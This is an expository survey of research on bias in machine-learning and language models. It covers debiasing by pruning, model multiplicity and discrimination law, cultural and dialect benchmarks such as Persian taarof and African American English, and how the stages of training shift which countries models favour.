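Pruning, which can make a bias worse, might also reduce it. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) took networks that had learned a spurious correlation and looked for a smaller network inside each one that relied on it less. They froze all the original weights and trained only a set of switches that turned each neuron or filter on or off.

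The switches were trained with two objectives. The first was to keep the predictions accurate, with extra weight on examples that break the correlation. If 95 percent of the pictures in a two-class task follow the shortcut, each of those gets a weight of 0.53 and each exception gets a weight of 10, so both kinds count equally in total. The second objective was to remove information about the shortcut. A separate small network was trained to predict the misleading attribute from the features that were still switched on, and the switches were adjusted to make it fail. The resulting subnetworks were competitive with the best existing methods without further training, and further training improved them.

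The original network had therefore already learned enough to do the task with less bias, but it had also learned the shortcut, and it used both. This is evidence against the idea that a model trained on skewed data learns nothing better than the shortcut.

This experiment only partly holds the data fixed, though. The photographs are the same, but the method needs a label for the misleading attribute on each one, and giving exceptions a weight of 10 has much the same effect as copying them. The experiment shows more clearly that pruning is not biased in itself. Pruning tends to harm rare groups when developers do it only to save space, but it can help those groups when developers use it for a different goal.

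### Choosing between equally accurate models

All these choices lead to the same practical situation, in which a developer could have had many different models with about the same accuracy. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, examine what follows from it. Suppose two hiring models each make 100 mistakes on 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 belong to group A and 200 to group B:

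| | Mistakes, group A | Mistakes, group B | Error rate, A | Error rate, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 60 | 40 | 7.5% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 80 | 20 | 10% | 10% |

Model 1's accuracy is no reason to prefer it. A company that uses it anyway, perhaps because the model finished training first, has made a decision that affects group B, even if nobody there realized they were making one. The company also can't justify the disparity as necessary for accuracy.

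Chance can mislead a developer who is looking for Model 2. If 20 models all have a true error rate of 15 percent for group B, and the developer tests each on a separate sample of 200 people from that group, the model that does best will appear to have an error rate of about 10 percent. A company that picks it will still get an error rate of about 15 percent in use. Developers can catch this by testing the chosen model on people whose records weren't used to choose it, but this is hardest for groups with few records.

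American discrimination law allowed for this idea long before machine learning. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, an employment practice can be unlawful because of its effects, even if the employer meant no harm. A worker must first show that the practice harms a protected group more than others. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer does so, the worker can win by identifying an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less disparity but that the employer refuses to adopt. Courts have followed similar steps in housing cases.

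Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that multiplicity makes this last step more important, because a less discriminatory model of similar accuracy will often exist. The company building the model is far better placed to find it than a rejected applicant, so they conclude that companies should be legally expected to search before they deploy. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, are more cautious. With enough computing power, somebody can nearly always find a model that looks fairer on past data, so almost every company would fail a purely numerical test. They propose asking whether the search was reasonable.

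An employer can also face legal risk for responding to racial disparities. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding a firefighters' exam because of the racial pattern in its results. An employer that compares models before scoring any applicants is in a better position because it has taken nothing away from anyone, but courts have said little about how this distinction applies to software.

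Federal regulators briefly moved towards requiring a search for less discriminatory models. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that its examiners had told lenders to look for such alternatives to their credit models. That April, an executive order directed agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing rules based on unequal effects, and in September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission began closing complaints based on such effects. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed to stop recognising these claims in lending.

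An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring these claims under the 1991 amendment, and states can enforce their own laws. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that included a failure to test its lending model for unequal effects. Because federal agencies have withdrawn, enforcement in late 2026 depends mainly on private plaintiffs and the states. A plaintiff who wants to show that a fairer model was available usually needs access to the company's data to train one.

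## Tests of whether models understand cultural and contextual meaning

Most of the experiments so far used questions with undisputed answers, such as whether a digit is odd or even. The meaning of a remark is harder to score because it depends on who says it and where. When an Iranian taxi driver tells a passenger, "Be my guest this time," he normally expects the passenger to insist on paying.

A model could go wrong here because its training taught it nothing about the custom (missing knowledge). It could also have learned about the custom and still take the offer at face value (unused knowledge). Or it could interpret the remark correctly but rate the driver as less intelligent because of his accent (prejudice about the speaker). Missing and unused knowledge are biases because the model systematically misreads what one group means. Prejudice about the speaker is a bias because the model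 treats people differently when they have said the same thing. More text about Iran should help with missing knowledge, but it may do nothing for the other two problems.

### Festivals and wildfires

*Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures* (Yu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) tested mainly for missing knowledge. The researchers showed 77 photographs of fires to nine vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. Thirty showed Western festivals, 37 showed festivals in China, Peru and Iran, and 10 showed emergencies such as wildfires. The researchers asked each model to name the cultural event or tradition in each picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the nine models.

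| Event | Country | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Opus | Qwen2.5-VL 72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burning Man | United States | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Las Fallas | Spain | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Guy Fawkes Night | Britain | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| Lewes Bonfire | England | 70 | 40 | 20 |
| Inti Raymi | Peru | 43 | 29 | 14 |
| Samhuinn | Scotland | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Sadeh | Iran | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Huobajie | China | 0 | 0 | 0 |
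| Emergencies | – | 100 | 100 | 70 |

None of the nine models identified a single picture of Huobajie, the torch festival of the Yi people, although two came from the Chinese company Alibaba. Yu and colleagues conclude that Western-centred training data cause these failures. But Samhuinn is Scottish, and no model did better on it than on the Andean festival Inti Raymi. A festival's fame seems to predict the scores better than whether it is Western. Fame may well affect the scores through the training data, since famous festivals appear in more photographs, but Yu and colleagues did not count how often each festival appears in any model's training data.

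The scores are also rough. Those for Guy Fawkes Night are all multiples of a third, so the test may have included only three pictures of it. The Lewes Bonfire is itself a Guy Fawkes celebration, so the answer "Guy Fawkes Night" is more incomplete than wrong. In one published example, GPT-4o correctly names Huobajie, which is hard to reconcile with its score of zero. Yu and colleagues did not test people, and I suspect most people outside China would not recognise Huobajie either. A model might also have been trained on plenty of text about the festival and still fail to recognise it in a photograph. A written question about the Yi torch festival would show whether the model lacks knowledge of it or only fails to recognise it in pictures.

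The emergency images test something else, because all of these models can describe a wildfire. Even so, Qwen2.5-VL 72B labelled a wildfire as Guy Fawkes Night, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mistook an emergency for Las Fallas. The wording of the question encouraged such mistakes by implying that every picture showed a cultural event. Yu and colleagues chose this wording as a stress test and suggest asking "What is shown in this image?" in future work. Without that comparison, it is unclear how many of the errors came from the question.

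### Persian politeness

The taxi driver's offer is an example of taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, in which people make offers they may not mean and decline things they want. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) presents a test of 450 short scenes set in Iran. The model plays one of two people and replies to a remark by the other. In 70 percent of the scenes, etiquette calls for taarof. For example, an employee whose boss asks, "Do you want some coffee?" should decline at first. In the rest, taarof would be out of place. For example, a chief executive whose employee has brought a traditional tea for everyone should accept it, because refusing could seem disrespectful.

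The researchers took the expected behaviour from academic and cultural references, and five native Persian speakers reviewed it. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply met the expectation. In a check on 50 replies, its judgements matched human ones 94 percent of the time. For comparison, 33 people each responded to 30 of the scenes.

| Percentage of expected replies | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
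| --- | --- | --- |
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five models from 2024 | 34 to 42 | 76 to 93 |

The models did about as well as people who had not grown up with the custom, but two further results suggest that they had learned more about it than their scores showed. When the researchers translated the scenes into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score where taarof was expected rose from 36.6 to 68.6 percent. GPT-4o gained 33 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25. The translation added no information about etiquette, so these models must already have learned a good deal about taarof that they did not use in English. Similarly, Llama 3 went from 37.2 to 57.6 percent on a smaller set of scenes after seeing just twelve examples, one for each topic in the test.

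The scenes were explicitly set in Iran, and native speakers reached 81.8 percent under the same conditions. This weakens the defense that the English replies were reasonable because two people speaking English in Iran may not both be Iranian. Removing the mention of Iran made almost no difference for the three largest models, which suggests that the mention had hardly influenced their answers.

An automatic classifier rated 84.5 percent of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 percent did what Persian etiquette required. Most of the failures were pleasant replies that broke the etiquette, such as thanking someone for an offer and accepting it, so a developer who tested only for politeness would not have noticed the problem.

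A correct reply can also come from a stereotype. Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote 110 pairs of scenes that differed only in whether the other person was a man or a woman. GPT-4o gave the expected reply to women 43.6 percent of the time and to men 30.9 percent. In one scene, a woman offers to pay for dinner. GPT-4o insisted on paying, as taarof requires, but explained that it is customary for the man to pay, although nothing in the prompt indicated that it was playing a man. The etiquette in these scenes was the same for both sexes, though Iranians may use more taarof with women in practice, so part of the gap could be accurate. A score based only on the reply would count the stereotype as cultural knowledge.

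### The same words in another dialect

African American English is a dialect with its own grammar. In "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream," for example, "be" means that this happens regularly. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used such sentences to test models for prejudice about the speaker. The researchers inserted tweets into prompts that did not mention race, such as "A person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities that a model gave to words such as "lazy" and "intelligent". One set had 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. Another had unpaired tweets in the two dialects.

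Linguists have long used the same design with people. In a matched-guise test, listeners hear recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers, often without knowing that the same person speaks in both. Any difference in their descriptions comes from the dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives the models linked most strongly to African American English included "dirty", "lazy" and "ignorant", and the models matched its speakers to less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7 percent of cases for African American English and 62.1 percent for standard English. For a defendant guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7 percent of cases for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English.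 These figures combine paired tweets, which have the same meaning in both dialects, and unpaired tweets, whose meanings can differ. The researchers report that both kinds gave consistent results.

Larger models predicted text in African American English better than smaller ones did, but they also associated the dialect more strongly with stereotypes, so ignorance of the dialect does not explain the association. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 each came in several sizes with the same architecture and training data. This makes the comparison close to a fixed-data one, although the published trend pools the model families. The stereotypes presumably came from the data, but how strongly a model expressed them also depended on its size.

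The comparison with people is the weakest part of the work. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' stereotypes were more negative than any researchers had recorded in Americans since 1933. But the people surveyed were asked about a named racial group, while the models responded to a way of writing. For a proper baseline, researchers would need to ask people to describe whoever wrote the same tweets. People do show this kind of prejudice. In an experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal and less trustworthy when he used African American English. It is still unclear whether the models are worse than people in this respect.

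Testers can easily miss the bias. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans by name, its top adjectives were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant".

The broadcaster DW describes a study in which researchers gave language models texts in standard German and in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Kölsch. In nearly all the tests, the models stereotyped dialect speakers, describing them as uneducated or as farm workers. Telling the models that a text was in dialect made the bias worse, whereas naming African Americans had produced compliments. This is probably because developers have worked hard to remove open racism from their models but have paid much less attention to prejudice against speakers of German dialects.

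Researchers were still finding dialect bias in 2026. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study in which language models associated different English dialects with different stereotypes. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses the paired tweets again and has models rate the writers on a scale, either one at a time or side by side. The bias was larger when the model saw both versions together. An employer who asks a model to choose between two applicants may therefore get a more biased result than one who asks for separate scores.

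### Accents

Speech allows a stricter test because two people can read the same words. The results so far depend a good deal on the task.

Accent makes little difference to accuracy on questions with one correct answer. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), one audio model answered 78.75 to 80.5 percent of spoken English questions correctly across American, British and Indian voices. Reversing the order of the answer options changed its accuracy by 1 to 5 points, so for most voices the order mattered at least as much as the accent.

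Open-ended tasks leave more room for bias. *VIBE* (2026) measures how much the distribution of a model's answers shifts with the speaker's accent. On a set of recordings of 24 people with various first languages, the average shift was 8.25 on its scale when models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. The ranking of models by bias was similar on a second set, with a correlation of 0.76. A shift is not always harmful, since advice can differ without being worse.

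*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compares the quality of models' answers across accents. LFM2-Audio's helpfulness ratings were 0.59 points lower for Eastern European accents than for southern British ones, while the largest gap between accents for Qwen3-Omni was only 0.14 points. The models were almost equally respectful to everyone, with 88 percent of comparisons ending in a tie. When a language model picked the best and worst answers from small groups, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. The evidence that some accents get worse answers is thus much weaker than the evidence that they get different ones.

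Speech-recognition errors can look like prejudice in these tests. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2026) examines speech-recognition software on recordings from the Pacific Northwest and links differences in error rates between ethnic groups to how people pronounce vowels. The effects were largest for African American speakers. If the software gets an applicant's words wrong, even an unprejudiced scorer may mark the applicant down. Testers can check for this by also giving the scorer a correct transcript. Any gap in scores that remains comes from the words rather than the sound.

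### Hate-speech detection since 2019

Prejudice about the speaker can also enter through the labels. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that markers of African American English were correlated with annotators' labels for offensive content in several widely used collections of tweets. Classifiers trained on these collections labelled tweets in the dialect as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told which dialect it was in. The tweets were the same, so the bias came from how annotators read them, and the classifiers learned it from the labels.

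This is one of the clearest cases of biased training data, but companies no longer have to train a classifier on labelled tweets to moderate posts. They can give a general language model a written policy and ask whether a post breaks it. The model's judgments then depend less on the old labels and more on what it learned about dialects from the rest of its training. Sap and colleagues' remedy of naming the dialect may not carry over, since doing so made language models harsher towards German dialect speakers.

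Bias in one model's labels can also cause a shortage in the data used to train newer models. Developers use automatic filters to remove offensive text before pretraining, and according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), these filters disproportionately remove African American English. The paper cites estimates that the dialect makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in major datasets. It also cites a finding that reward models are about 4 percent less accurate on texts in the dialect.

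### Whether more data would help

Very few experiments have trained otherwise identical models on culturally balanced and unbalanced data, so most claims about what balancing would achieve are guesses. The closest evidence comes from studies that changed the amount of data from different cultures without equalising it, or that measured those amounts and compared them with the models' errors.

Broader data do help when a model lacks knowledge. Many developers of models that match pictures with captions keep only the pairs with English captions. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained on such data with models trained on pairs from the whole world. The English filter made the models worse at cultural understanding and at recognising pictures from poorer households, but better on standard benchmarks, so those benchmarks did not reveal the harm. Training on worldwide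 data first and English data afterwards improved cultural understanding without lowering the standard scores. Using worldwide data widened the range of examples but did not equalise their number per culture.

More training data can help models less with words that have several meanings. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, built a test in Arabic and English with about 58,000 names of people, places and other things associated with Arab or Western culture. In Arabic, models struggled with names that appeared very often in the training data as well as with rare ones, because many of the frequent names are also ordinary words. The name Said, for example, is also the Arabic word for "happy", and Arabic has no capital letters to mark the difference. The gap between Arab and Western names was smaller in English.

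If a word appears 900 times as an adjective and 100 times as a name in the training text, doubling the text doubles both counts and leaves the adjective nine times as common. Naous and Xu also trace part of the problem to tokenisation, which gives a frequent word a single token whatever it means in the sentence. Larger Arabic vocabularies made this worse. Words that Arabic shares with other languages in the same script, such as Persian, caused similar problems. More examples of the word as a name might help, but counting how often the word appears would not reveal the shortage.

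One of the five models in the taarof test, Dorna, is a version of Llama 3 with further training on Persian text. It gave the expected reply in 40.7 percent of the scenes that called for taarof, slightly less often than Llama 3 itself. General Persian text evidently did not teach the model when to apply the custom.

Models that are skilled in a language do not reliably reflect the values of its speakers. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared models' answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with the values that people reported in surveys. Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills also matched the surveys better, but this was not true of OpenAI's models. Models' survey answers can be unstable, which makes small differences hard to interpret, but the contrast between the two families is a reason not to treat fluency as a sign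 of cultural understanding.

The way models process other languages may partly explain this. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, examined the Llama 2 models, whose training text was mostly English. A language model computes its next word in a series of layers, and researchers can work out which word a middle layer would produce if processing stopped there. When Llama 2 translated the French *fleur* into Chinese, the middle layers produced the English word "flower", and the Chinese word appeared only near the end. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may represent concepts that belong to no language but are closer to English than to others.

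Zhong, Cheng and colleagues found in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) that models trained on large amounts of Japanese used both Japanese and English in their middle layers, while Llama 2 used only English. One of the Japanese models was trained on balanced amounts of text in the two languages, so balancing text by language can change a model's internal processing. This does not show that English-like processing causes cultural mistakes. An offer of coffee may mean something different in Persian than in English, even if the concept of a flower is much the same in French and Chinese. An experiment could train models on different shares of Persian text and check whether their middle layers and their scores on taarof (Persian ritual politeness) change together.

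Balancing the amount of training text in each dialect may not remove prejudice about its speakers. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the web contains parodies of African American English as well as genuine examples. If much of the text in one dialect came from people making fun of it, equal amounts of text would not portray the dialects equally. Equal group sizes can still leave associations unequal, as with the picture agency's doctors.

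Developers would also have to decide which groups to balance. In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries and asked which three parts of their identity mattered most to their culture. Overall, people chose religion or tradition most often (48 percent), ahead of family (39 percent) and nationality (36 percent). In Indonesia, 74 percent chose ethnicity or tribe, as did 70 percent in Nigeria, but only 12 percent did in Italy. A dataset with equal numbers of pictures from each country could still contain nothing about an ethnic group such as the Yi.

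### When annotators disagree

Better labels could remedy some of these failures, but only where there is a right answer to record. Havens, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, trained classifiers to find gender-biased descriptions in the University of Edinburgh's archive catalogue. One entry describes how Susan Binnie Anderson, a doctor born in 1898, "found it difficult to keep her medical career going" as a young married woman with two small children.

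One reader may object that the entry presents marriage and motherhood as natural obstacles to a career and ignores the society that made them obstacles. Another may see an accurate account of a hard life. The entry does not mention whether her husband had similar difficulties. Both readers understand every word, and more training would not necessarily make them agree.

Five people had labelled the catalogue's descriptions for stereotypes and for omissions, such as naming a man but calling the woman beside him only his mistress. Havens and colleagues found that agreement between them averaged 0.427 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of one person's labels that match another's with the share of the other's labels that the first person found. The researchers merged the five people's labels into one set to train the classifiers. On average, the merged set included 99.6 percent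 of a person's labels, but each person had marked only about two thirds of the labels in the set.

The merged set therefore labels as biased many descriptions that some annotators did not mark. If one annotator in five sees a stereotype in ten descriptions and the other four do not, the merged set labels all ten as biased, while a majority vote would label none of them that way. In both cases, a model learns a definite answer to a question on which people disagreed. If the one annotator belongs to the community that the descriptions are about, the majority vote removes that community's view from all ten labels, and a model that reproduces the labels perfectly will leave it out too.

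The best classifier had an F1 of 0.761 against the merged labels, much higher than the annotators' scores against each other. But the classifier had learned from merged labels, whereas the annotators were compared with one another's separate judgements, so the difference does not mean that software recognises bias more reliably than people do.

Havens and colleagues then discussed the labels with ten people who work with the university's collections. They conclude that bias depends on context and changes over time, and that a correction can help one community while harming another. They think software should flag possibly biased descriptions and leave the decision to the staff.

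Developers can keep annotators' disagreement in the data. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) trained a model to predict each annotator's label separately. It performed as well as or better than models trained on majority labels, and it showed where annotators were likely to disagree. Like Siththaranjan and colleagues' method for rewards, this approach shows the disagreement but does not settle whose judgement a company should follow. It also cannot recover the views of a community with no annotators.

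### Whether culture can be data

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) argue in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* that developers treat culture as the sum of its data points, such as facts about landmarks and answers to surveys on values. They cite the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who observed that a wink and a twitch are the same movement of the eyelid, but only the wink is a message. A model could score 90 percent on questions about a culture and still miss such differences. Orlowski and colleagues argue that only the people in a particular conversation can say whether a reply fits their culture, so no general benchmark can measure that fit.

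Taarof is a good test of this claim because a ritual offer and a sincere one can use the same words. Gohari Sadr and colleagues trained the smallest Llama 3 model on 532 examples and tested it on 105 unseen scenes. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good replies, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of good and bad replies to make the good ones more probable relative to the bad ones.

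| Percentage of expected replies | Before training | Fine-tuning | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taarof expected | 37.2 | 59.0 | 79.5 |
| Taarof out of place | 63.0 | 77.8 | 70.4 |
| All scenes | 43.8 | 63.8 | 77.1 |

With DPO, the model came close to native speakers' score of 81.8 percent where taarof was expected. It also improved where taarof was out of place, so it had not just learned to refuse everything. In one scenario, a professor offers a student the better chair. Before training, the model had the student say, "Thank you, professor." Afterwards, it had the student insist that the professor sit first. A few hundred well-chosen examples improved results far more than Dorna's general training on Persian text did. DPO did much better than fine-tuning where taarof was expected and somewhat worse where it was not.

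This is strong evidence that models can learn such customs from data, but weaker evidence that the model can recognise what a person means by a gesture. GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and also judged the results, so the model may partly have learned GPT-4's version of taarof. The test scenes covered the same twelve topics as the training scenes, and each required only one reply. Real taarof can take several rounds, and a passenger has to notice when a driver who keeps refusing the money actually means it.

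Orlowski and colleagues still ask for data, but they want it to be high-quality and about clearly defined settings, a description that fits the taarof scenes. Their remaining disagreement with the benchmark is over who decides whether a reply is right. They would have users from the culture judge real conversations, whereas the taarof test relies on a written rule that native speakers themselves did not follow in almost one scene in five.

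## Comparisons of language models before and after each stage of training

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and some publish a copy of the model after each one. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model can continue a text but often does not answer questions. Developers then fine-tune it on example requests with good answers. The last stage, preference training, uses raters' choices between answers. Developers call the last two stages post-training.

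If a bias appears or grows between copies of a model from before and after a training stage, that stage contributed to it. Bias here usually means that a model mentions, favours or agrees with some groups more than others. For dialects, it also includes differences in the model's errors.

This design shows when a bias arose, but each stage changes several things at once. Every stage brings new data, and preference training also brings a new objective. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, also point out that data from late in training have more influence on a model's behaviour, so a small late dataset can change a model a great deal even if it is no more skewed than the web.

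Fine-tuning is easier to interpret than preference training because it normally keeps the objective of pretraining, which is to make the next token in the training text as probable as possible. If 12 percent of the example answers about food describe Japanese food, the model that best fits those examples describes Japanese food 12 percent of the time, so the objective does not reward exaggeration. When a bias grows during fine-tuning, the new examples are therefore the first place to look for the cause. The cause may still lie elsewhere, because developers often repeat a small set of examples several times, and a network may generalize a pattern from one topic to another. Preference training, by contrast, can exaggerate a preference in its data, turning a 60 percent majority among raters into 98 percent of a model's answers.

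### Questions about a culture that name none

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tests eight models on 1,320 questions about culture in 24 languages. The questions covered subjects from dances to commodity markets, and the models were instructed to choose the place themselves each time. Another model listed the countries in each answer. The researchers checked 264 of its lists by hand and found 98 percent of them correct.

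The models chose a country where the language of the question is official about two thirds of the time. Among the other countries, they chose Japan most often overall, followed by the United States. Japan led in five of the eight models, the United States led in two, and they tied in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' 10,560 answers to English questions mentioned Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times. These questions have no right answer, and the study did not compare the models with people, who might also pick Japan often if they had to pick a country.

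The researchers compared eight base models with their post-trained versions, in English only, to find out when this preference arises. The table gives the average number of mentions per 1,320 questions. Evenness (normalised entropy) is 1 if a model mentions all its countries equally often and 0 if it mentions only one.

| | Base models | Post-trained models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 148 | 341 |
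| United States | 299 | 343 |
| India | 146 | 92 |
| China | 70 | 97 |
| France | 53 | 23 |
| Questions without a usable answer | 243 | 13 |
| Evenness | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that post-training concentrates answers on Japan and the United States, but the evidence is good only for Japan. The base models left many more questions unanswered, which lowers all their counts. Per 100 answered questions, mentions of Japan rose from 14 to 26 after post-training, while mentions of the United States fell from 28 to 26. The raw count for the United States rose only because the post-trained models answered more questions.

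The two kinds of model were also given different prompts. Base models need worked examples to answer questions, and two of the examples named a country. The researchers counted answers that repeated those countries as unanswered. As a check, they also gave the base models' prompt to three post-trained models. Japan and the United States were still prominent, although the two smaller models' answers depended more on the prompt.

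The results also differed by company, which the average doesn't show. Mentions of China rose in all three sizes of Qwen2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and went from 32 to 310 in the smallest. They fell in the other five models, which are from American and French companies. So post-training pushed most of these models towards Japan, and Alibaba's towards China as well.

The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models allow a finer comparison because the institute also publishes the copy saved between fine-tuning and preference training. The finished versions have had preference training and some further reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

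| Model | Stage | No usable answer | Japan | United States | Evenness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 7B | Base | 109 | 64 | 97 | 0.84 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Fine-tuned | 252 | 130 | 520 | 0.63 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Finished | 53 | 163 | 566 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Base | 155 | 61 | 216 | 0.77 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Fine-tuned | 33 | 361 | 390 | 0.65 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Finished | 44 | 221 | 368 | 0.71 |
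| Olmo 3 7B | Base | 608 | 35 | 186 | 0.74 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Fine-tuned | 85 | 395 | 212 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Finished | 41 | 478 | 171 | 0.64 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Fine-tuned | 88 | 453 | 213 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Finished | 200 | 386 | 289 | 0.68 |

(Olmo 3 7B Think, a version that reasons before it answers, starts from the same base model as Olmo 3 7B.)

Evenness fell most during fine-tuning in every case, but the favoured country differed. Per 100 answered questions, fine-tuning raised OLMo 2 7B's mentions of the United States from 8 to 49. In Olmo 3 7B, it raised mentions of Japan from 5 to 32 and lowered mentions of the United States from 26 to 17. The last stage had no consistent effect, making the answers of OLMo 2 32B more even and those of Olmo 3 7B slightly less even.

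Fernandez de Landa and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data. This is the most likely explanation, since the objective stays the same at that stage. However, they did not count how often the example answers mention Japan, which anyone could do because the institute publishes the examples. Pretraining data probably matter as well. The eight models tended to name more countries when answering in languages with more web text (a rank correlation of 0.84).

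Assuming a default country can do more harm when the question is about a fact. *Location Not Found* (2026) tests 32 models on 2,156 questions in 12 languages about facts that vary by place, such as laws, dates and measurements. The models tended to give the US answer even when the question was not in English, and post-trained models did so more than their base versions. A Spaniard who asks in Spanish for the legal age to buy alcohol needs the answer for Spain, which is 18, not the US answer of 21.

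### Taking sides between countries

Alibaba's models also changed the most in a study of international disputes. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave seven base models and their post-trained versions short accounts of conflicts between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that entered its airspace, and the governments disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate. The models had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and the order of the options, so a model that always sided with the defender or always chose option A would not look biased towards a country.

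The favouritism scores are in log-odds, where 0 means a model is equally likely to side with either country. In English, the base version of Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 for China, which is not significantly different from 0. The post-trained version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. It also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one called Bretherland, so it was not just repeating facts about China.

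Six of the seven models moved towards their maker's country or region. Models from the three Western companies moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. With only seven models, chance would produce a split at least this uneven one time in eight. Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly favouring China.

Bladon and Bent conclude that the bias originates in post-training. The neutral base models are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a base model may have a preference that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of 0.0004 in English, so its preference between them means little. Qwen's base model answered in the required form, so Qwen provides the strongest evidence for their conclusion. But when the post-trained Qwen had to explain its reasoning in a sentence or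 two before choosing, it chose China only about half the time, although its probabilities still favored China.

The contrast in the study's title is also misleading, because post-training uses data too. Alibaba's example answers or its raters may favour China, or a rule meant for another purpose may have made the model favour China as a side effect. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these explanations is right, because companies reveal too little about the later stages of training.

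### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two fine-tuning datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, so that they could separate the base model's influence from that of the fine-tuning data. They trained each combination with three random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance.

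The study measures 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. In the test for anchoring, a model decides what share of a budget to allocate, and in one version it is first asked whether it intends to allocate more than 74 percent. The score, from −1 to 1, reflects how far the extra question moves the answer. Most of the 32 are not biases between groups, though stereotyping and favouring one's own group are included. The results are therefore about how tendencies survive fine-tuning in general, and only indirectly about how models treat different people.

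Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias scores than models fine-tuned on the same examples, which suggests that the fine-tuning data did not determine the biases. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when each model is closer to its own group than to the other. It was 0.104 when the models were grouped by base, 0.028 when they were grouped by fine-tuning data, and 0.014 when they were grouped at random. Individual scores varied somewhat between seeds, but averaging over the seeds recovered much of the pattern.

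Itzhak and colleagues therefore conclude that pretraining is the main source. The same ordering appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. Still, 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlapped a good deal. When the researchers compared the models scenario by scenario, the scores were 0.066 and 0.034, both statistically significant, so the fine-tuning data did have some effect. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and pretraining objective, so a difference between them need not come from their pretraining data. In the main experiment, the researchers used a fine-tuning method that saves computation by adding a limited set of adjustable parameters, which may have restricted how much the new examples could change.

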